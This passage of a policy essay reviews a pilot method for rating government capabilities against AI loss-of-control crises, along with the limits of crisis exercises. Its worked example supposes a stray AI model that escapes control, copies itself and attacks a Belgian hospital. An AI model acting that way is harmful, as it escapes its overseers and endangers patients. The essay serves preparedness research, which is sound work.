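Mengesha and colleagues then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off computing power. A rater judges each capability in each scenario on three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and two scales from 1 to 3. Suppose the capability is an order to switch off one group of rented computers, and the scenario is the stray model near London that attacks a Belgian hospital. The ratings in this example are invented but follow the pilot's definitions.

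| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes | The model is attacking from those computers |
| Effectiveness | 2 (partial) | The order stops this copy, but there may be others |
| Necessary: would the response fail without it? | No | The rental company could suspend the customer itself |
| Externalities: how much harm does the order do? | 2 (significant) | A clinic that uses the same computers loses its records for a day |
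| Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | Parliament would first have to create the power |

The rater also has to decide when the government would act. In this case the government could not give the order until somebody had traced the attack, so the rating depends on how much damage the model would have done by then.

Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability scores a point in a scenario if it is applicable, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its externalities are at most 2. A capability that passed in 20 of 28 scenarios would score 20/28, or 0.71. An order to switch off every data centre in the country might rate 3 for effectiveness, but it would fail because it would also rate 3 for externalities. Whether a government could improvise the capability doesn't affect the score, because the purpose is to find out what to prepare.

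### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of those 13 were applicable, at least partly effective and without a substitute. They conclude that a single missing capability could make the whole response fail. If that is right, partial preparation helps very little. Even if a government had all 12 and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 28% (0.9^12).

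The conclusion is probably too strong. A capability counted even if it was only partly effective, and in a real emergency an incomplete response often still limits the damage. A government that could find a stray model but not delete every copy would be better off than one that could do neither.

The pilot also compared five decision rules, including one that counts only capabilities decisive enough to change the course of the crisis. Two forms of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule, so the researchers suggest that a government could start there before deciding how much risk it will accept. They recommend two inexpensive steps, which are naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking now which companies and allies would help. Crimson Contagion and the run on Northern Rock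 support naming a lead institution in advance, because in both cases it was unclear who was in charge.

But the rules agree partly because four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2, so they favour similar capabilities. Under the rule that requires an effectiveness of 3, mobilising institutions scored only 0.04, while containing a model already in use scored highest, at 0.32. Coordination helps a little in nearly every scenario but rarely ends the crisis.

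A more basic reason for caution is that the research team did the rating itself, with no more than two raters per capability. Mengesha and colleagues say they hold the ranking "lightly" and present the pilot mainly as a demonstration of the method. Rating all 65 capabilities properly would take thousands of expert judgements. The method shows what to prepare but not when to use it, so it does not supply the triggers that emergency laws need.

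### What players cannot rehearse

Players in an exercise do not face the consequences of their decisions. Someone playing a minister can close a country's data centres without having to deal with the hospitals that depend on them, the operators' lawyers or voters. Public Health England admitted that Exercise Cygnus had relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react, partly because there was no live news coverage. Players considered mass burials and rationing hospital care without much thought about the public response. Exercises may therefore make governments look more decisive than they would be in a real crisis.

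The people who write a scenario decide much of what the players learn from it. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND's team deliberately emphasised loss of control. The government in the scenario learns within a week that AI agents are responsible, so the players don't have to work out the cause themselves, which may be the hardest part of a real crisis. The results also depend on who plays. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, who may worry more about AI than a typical cabinet does.

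Most exercises also stop before politicians decide which institutions to keep. Nothing in Cygnus, for example, suggested that ministers would abolish Public Health England, the agency that ran the exercise, during the next pandemic. Players usually assume the existing agencies will remain and ask whether they can cope. They seldom play the finance minister who wants to cut an agency's budget, the rival department that wants to take over its work or the company that would prefer a weaker regulator.

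Designers could add a final turn set six months after the emergency, in which players have to divide a fixed budget, answer a hostile inquiry and decide whether the AI testing body keeps its role. Players would not face real consequences, but they might discover in advance which institutions no one was willing to defend.
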